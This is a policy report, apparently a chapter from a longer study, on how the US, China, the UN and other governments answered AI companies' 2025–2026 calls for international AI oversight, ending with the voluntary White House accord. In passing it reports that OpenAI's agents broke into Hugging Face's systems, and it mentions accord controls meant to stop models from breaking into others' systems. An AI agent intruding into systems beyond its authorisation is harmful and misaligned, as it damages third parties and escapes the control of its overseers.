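That is a fair reply if a joint project's members could actually stop it. Votes on a governing council would give them little control if the host country could seize the data centre by force and keep the model. Placing the computers in several countries, so that none could finish a large training run alone, would reduce this risk, but it would also slow the work and give spies more sites to target.

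## How governments answered in 2025 and 2026

Only governments can create an international inspectorate, and the United States' consent matters most because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based there. The Trump administration rejected global governance of AI in September 2025, a year before Altman and Amodei took their concerns to the UN Security Council. By the time they spoke, China was building its own organisation, and twenty other countries wanted to explore creating a body much like the one OpenAI had proposed in 2023.

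### The American refusal

The Security Council held an open debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Speakers called the technology a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that officials and industry figures spoke that week of the need for international mechanisms to control AI. At the debate, however, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI and govern it globally (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

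Trump had been a little more open to international verification the day before. He told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. His proposal did not extend to inspecting AI itself.

Kratsios repeated the refusal in February 2026 at the Delhi summit, where Altman again suggested something like the IAEA. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes one of his themes as rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". The administration wanted other countries to adopt advanced AI, preferably American, and to govern it themselves.

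This position has serious arguments behind it. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tabassi and colleagues cite. A world body would therefore restrict American companies more than anyone else's, and most of its voting governments would have nothing of their own to restrict. Nobody could yet verify that China was keeping to the same limits.

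The argument about sovereignty is weaker. A country that relies on American AI can lose access to it regardless of its own laws, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. An international body might at least give that country a say in decisions about access.

The administration does support some international groupings. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth. Pax Silica partly resembles Amodei's proposed coalition for sharing chips, but its founding declaration is not binding.

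### What the United Nations created

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025, neither of which has any power over AI developers. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years, assess existing research and publish a yearly report. They may not prescribe policy, and their remit excludes military AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

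The panel is close to what Suleyman and Schmidt asked for in 2023 and has the same weakness, because it cannot require a company to hand over tests of an unreleased model. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. In their first report, in July 2026, they argued that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. They still declined to recommend any policy, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

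The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting that first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states were invited, along with companies, academics and campaign groups. Participants can discuss rules but not make them, and the present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. At the opening, Secretary-General Guterres called for a global system of governance. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

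The more than 1,500 written submissions received before the Geneva session show why it is hard to persuade even governments that support the UN to accept an inspectorate. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computers, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. For a country with no frontier developer, the pressing problem is too little AI, which an inspectorate would not fix. The IAEA's founders dealt with a similar problem by offering nuclear technology along with inspections, whereas OpenAI's 2023 proposal offered only inspections.

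### China's organisation

China based its proposal on what those governments want. Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific countries later that year. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, Tabassi and colleagues report. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation.

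As described, the organisation would spread technology as the IAEA does, but would not share its role of carrying out inspections. That makes it easy for governments to join, since they would get access to expertise, and perhaps to Chinese models, without having to open their laboratories to anyone. But it would do little about the dangers that led Altman to cite the IAEA.

China also presents itself as the defender of global governance against American refusal. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described the Security Council meeting of September 2026 in those terms. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and against major powers seeking "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).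 He named nobody, but the description broadly fits American export controls and Pax Silica.

Fu wanted countries to promote open models, the kind China's leading developers mostly release. An open model protects its users from an American embargo because they can run their own copy, but an inspectorate could not recall those copies. China did not offer in any of these statements to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories. Supporters of an inspectorate would still have needed that commitment from Beijing even if the United States had agreed.

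### The call from twenty countries

On Monday 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a joint appeal. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from twenty countries, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and the appeal remained open for others to sign.

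The signatories wanted three things:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

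The third request is the closest any large group of governments has come to OpenAI's 2023 proposal. It includes a capability threshold, standards and verification. But crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting, whereas OpenAI wanted it to bring a developer under an authority that could restrict deployment. The signatories also asked only to "explore" this, and they set no date. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described them as urging binding safety measures, which is true of the testing but overstates what they asked for on the institution.

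The signatories include Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, as expected, but more surprisingly, neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU had all joined Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group, in June, so they evidently saw no conflict between belonging to it and supporting a new safety institution.

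The group formed quickly, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Carney had his own plan for a "technology stability" body to help set norms, which recalls the Financial Stability Board he once chaired and the board that Suleyman and Bremmer proposed in 2023. Støre said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered.

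### Trump's speech and the Security Council meeting

In his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump said that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and that he would not stifle something that was going to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. "We're leading now over China by a lot," he added (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He also promised that the United States would be very careful.

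Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council the next day. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke first. He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control, and asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman followed in person, and then Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video.

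Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the requests. Altman asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and dangers of frontier models, and for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another about new vulnerabilities. Stanciuc reports that the standards were meant partly to let countries compare evidence and verify compliance.

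Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, systems for evaluation and verification, and common standards for testing, along with notification of incidents that matter to global security. His example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The 1975 treaty on biological weapons already forbids its members to develop them by any means. A new agreement would add something only if it made states responsible for what their companies' models will help customers do, or if it included a way to verify compliance, which the 1975 treaty lacks. Amodei's proposal had one political advantage, because Trump had proposed AI verification for the same treaty a year earlier.

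According to these accounts, neither executive asked for an inspectorate. Amodei came closer, because he wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, as an inspectorate would. But he left open who would do this, and two rivals can check on each other without an organisation, as the Americans and Soviets did with satellites. Altman had mentioned the IAEA in Delhi seven months earlier, but at the Council he spoke more generally of times when rival countries had come together "in the face of a powerful new technology", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

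Altman's strictest statement was about companies. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and that nobody should train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. This requirement would apply before training, much earlier than the tests OpenAI had proposed to Congress in June. He did not specify who would judge the case. If the developer does, the rule amounts to a promise to be careful. An outside judge would need access and the power to block training.

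Delangue, whose company had been the victim of the July attack, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, so that others could learn from an attack. He also warned against letting fear-based stories about AI drive decisions, and wanted more open-source tools so that a few companies or countries would not hold all the power.

Several governments welcomed the warnings. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the Council that the executives were saying they could not be left to prevent disaster themselves, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age, when governments also had to regulate a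 technology to get the best from it.

Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He instead offered allies a share in the benefits. Because the United States can veto any Council resolution, his opposition to such a structure ruled out creating one through the Council for the time being. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but was still involved (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

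### The US-China channel and Singapore's convention

Xi arrived in Washington while the Council was meeting. On 26 September, after a three-day summit, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the working groups it set up. The White House also said the two presidents had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

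The channel gives Altman and Amodei part of what they had asked for, a way to report incidents. The US Treasury secretary had already discussed a notification mechanism with China before they spoke, so they cannot claim much credit. The channel helps mainly after something has gone wrong. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, the US government could explain that it was an accident before China mistook it for an attack. Neither side has to limit what it builds or allow the other to inspect it.

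Modest arrangements like these have sometimes led to larger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than two months later they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. But negotiators had been working on a test ban for years, and seismometers and air sampling could already detect many explosions. The American and Chinese governments have no comparable draft agreement on AI, and methods for verifying one are still being developed.

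On the same Saturday, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause while the United States and China were accelerating, but he thought institutions could still set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). He had in mind common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026).

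In a framework convention, states agree on aims and a procedure for meeting, and leave binding limits to later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and binding cuts in 1987. They also adopted a climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which the United States never ratified. The method suits subjects where states cannot yet agree on limits, but it lets a reluctant power join the convention and stay out of the protocol. Even the two years between the ozone agreements would be a long time in AI.

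### The White House accord

Trump answered the executives on 29 September, when he and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document with one page for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Neither Altman nor Hassabis signed. Altman was on stage at an OpenAI conference that day.

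Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
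3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

The design is sensible, and banks organise their risk control in much the same way. Unlike Hassabis's plan for a 30-day review, the accord covers training as well as release. It also responds to the summer's break-ins. A company that sincerely carried out all four layers would probably be safer than most were at the start of 2026.

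The accord's weakness is that the auditors report to the company's own board, and Mascellino describes no duty to tell the government or the public what they find. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In June OpenAI had asked Congress for yearly audits backed by enforceable consequences and, in time, compulsory government testing, but the accord includes neither the consequences nor the testing.

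Trump, with the executives standing behind him, told reporters at the White House that the agreement was "almost like a constitution". He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that congressional elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The accord let the president respond to those worries without a law, and in the same appearance he backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

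The executives' requests at the Security Council had fared very differently by then.

| Request | Who made it | What the US government had accepted by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Common international standards for testing | Altman and Amodei | Companies would meet to write standards; no international process |
| Incident reporting | Altman and Amodei | A channel with China; no worldwide system |
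| Secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Altman | A domestic clearinghouse under the Treasury, ordered in June |
| A ban on using AI for biological weapons | Amodei | No new agreement |
| Verification of countries' commitments | Amodei; Altman as a purpose of standards | No new global structure |

### October and after

On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down appeals for wider cooperation with China, despite the progress at the summit. This does not necessarily mean he had abandoned the incident channel, which Amodei was still praising in November. The US government seems to have been willing to exchange warnings with China but not to negotiate common limits.

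On the same day, Altman called the accord "a good start" and "much better than nothing" in an interview with Vanity Fair, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*. He conceded that in some sense it had "no real power", but thought people would point to it and that it would have some force between the companies. He said more would be needed over time. In an earlier interview with the magazine, on 11 September, he had said that the United States and China could agree on safety standards and a way to check that each side complied.

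Norway and Finland kept their group together and hosted a virtual meeting of leaders on 28 October. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme there for reporting AI incidents, so that other countries and companies could learn from a failure, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). A small group of countries could start the scheme without American or Chinese consent. But most serious incidents are likely to involve American or Chinese models, so the scheme depends on whether the developers of those models report to it.

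AI companies might report more incidents if the information went to engineers elsewhere before it went to a prosecutor. American pilots have had a similar arrangement since 1976. They can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and a prompt report can spare them a penalty. Such an arrangement is easier to make for near misses in AI than for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where another company has suffered damage and may want to sue.

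By early December, neither Singapore's convention nor the institution the Nordic appeal called for had visibly led to treaty negotiations. The main occasions ahead were Britain's G20 presidency and the next session of the Global Dialogue, both in 2027. The G20 may matter more because it is small enough to negotiate and includes the United States and China.

### Did Washington refuse, or did the companies settle?

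One reading of these events is that the companies asked for international rules and the American government refused, and the dates support it. Kratsios ruled out global governance in September 2025 and again in February 2026, long before the accord, so the companies' signatures cannot have caused the refusal. Trump repeated the refusal the day before Altman and Amodei spoke, and Kratsios did so again while they were at the meeting. Nothing suggests that a bolder request would have done better, since a president who rejected common standards was not going to accept an authority that could block the release of an American model.

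The companies also had much to lose from a public fight, as the June restrictions on Anthropic's models had shown. Tabassi and colleagues note that in the same month Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limited how the government used their products. An executive who refused to sign would have given up influence over what came next, and the accord does at least mention future laws.

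On the other reading, the companies accepted a weaker substitute and did not press for more. The best evidence is what they asked for, and by 23 September Altman and Amodei were no longer asking for the institution the United States was refusing to create. Two days earlier, twenty countries had offered to explore one, with standards and verification, but the accounts of the Council meeting do not record either man supporting it. Supporting the offer would have hurt them less than defying Trump outright, and it would have shown the governments that had signed that the industry was serious.

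Six days after the Council meeting, Amodei and Brockman stood behind the president while he presented self-regulation as the answer. None of the reports mentions any condition they attached to their signatures, such as a date for legislation. Brockman was not neutral. The Straits Times reports that he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, in addition to their gift to Leading the Future. Such donations buy access, which Brockman could have used to argue for international rules, but it is not publicly known whether he did.

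The companies' behaviour that month was mixed. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. He told Vanity Fair that it had recently paused a training run to make more progress on alignment and monitoring, and it also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. If the account is accurate, these were real sacrifices. But ABC News pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the week or so after their first calls to pace the frontier.

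The industry was also divided, so it is too simple to say that "the companies asked". Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the regulator that Hassabis wanted, and on 29 September, at the president's invitation, he praised "robust internal controls". The accord may have been Meta's preferred outcome. It clearly was not enough for Anthropic, whose chief executive in November outlined compulsory evaluators and a power to block training. OpenAI falls somewhere between them, since Altman said that more was needed but did not say what he would do to get it.

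Both readings can be partly right. The American government refused an international body with power over developers, and would very probably have done so whatever the executives said. But the companies are responsible for what they could do without its agreement. OpenAI's 2023 plan began with companies voluntarily adopting what an international agency might one day require. Anthropic has taken such a step by admitting outside evaluators, and Google already lets Britain's AI Security Institute test its models. Any of the six signatories could offer the countries in the Nordic group similar access, within the limits of American export rules, and let them publish their findings.
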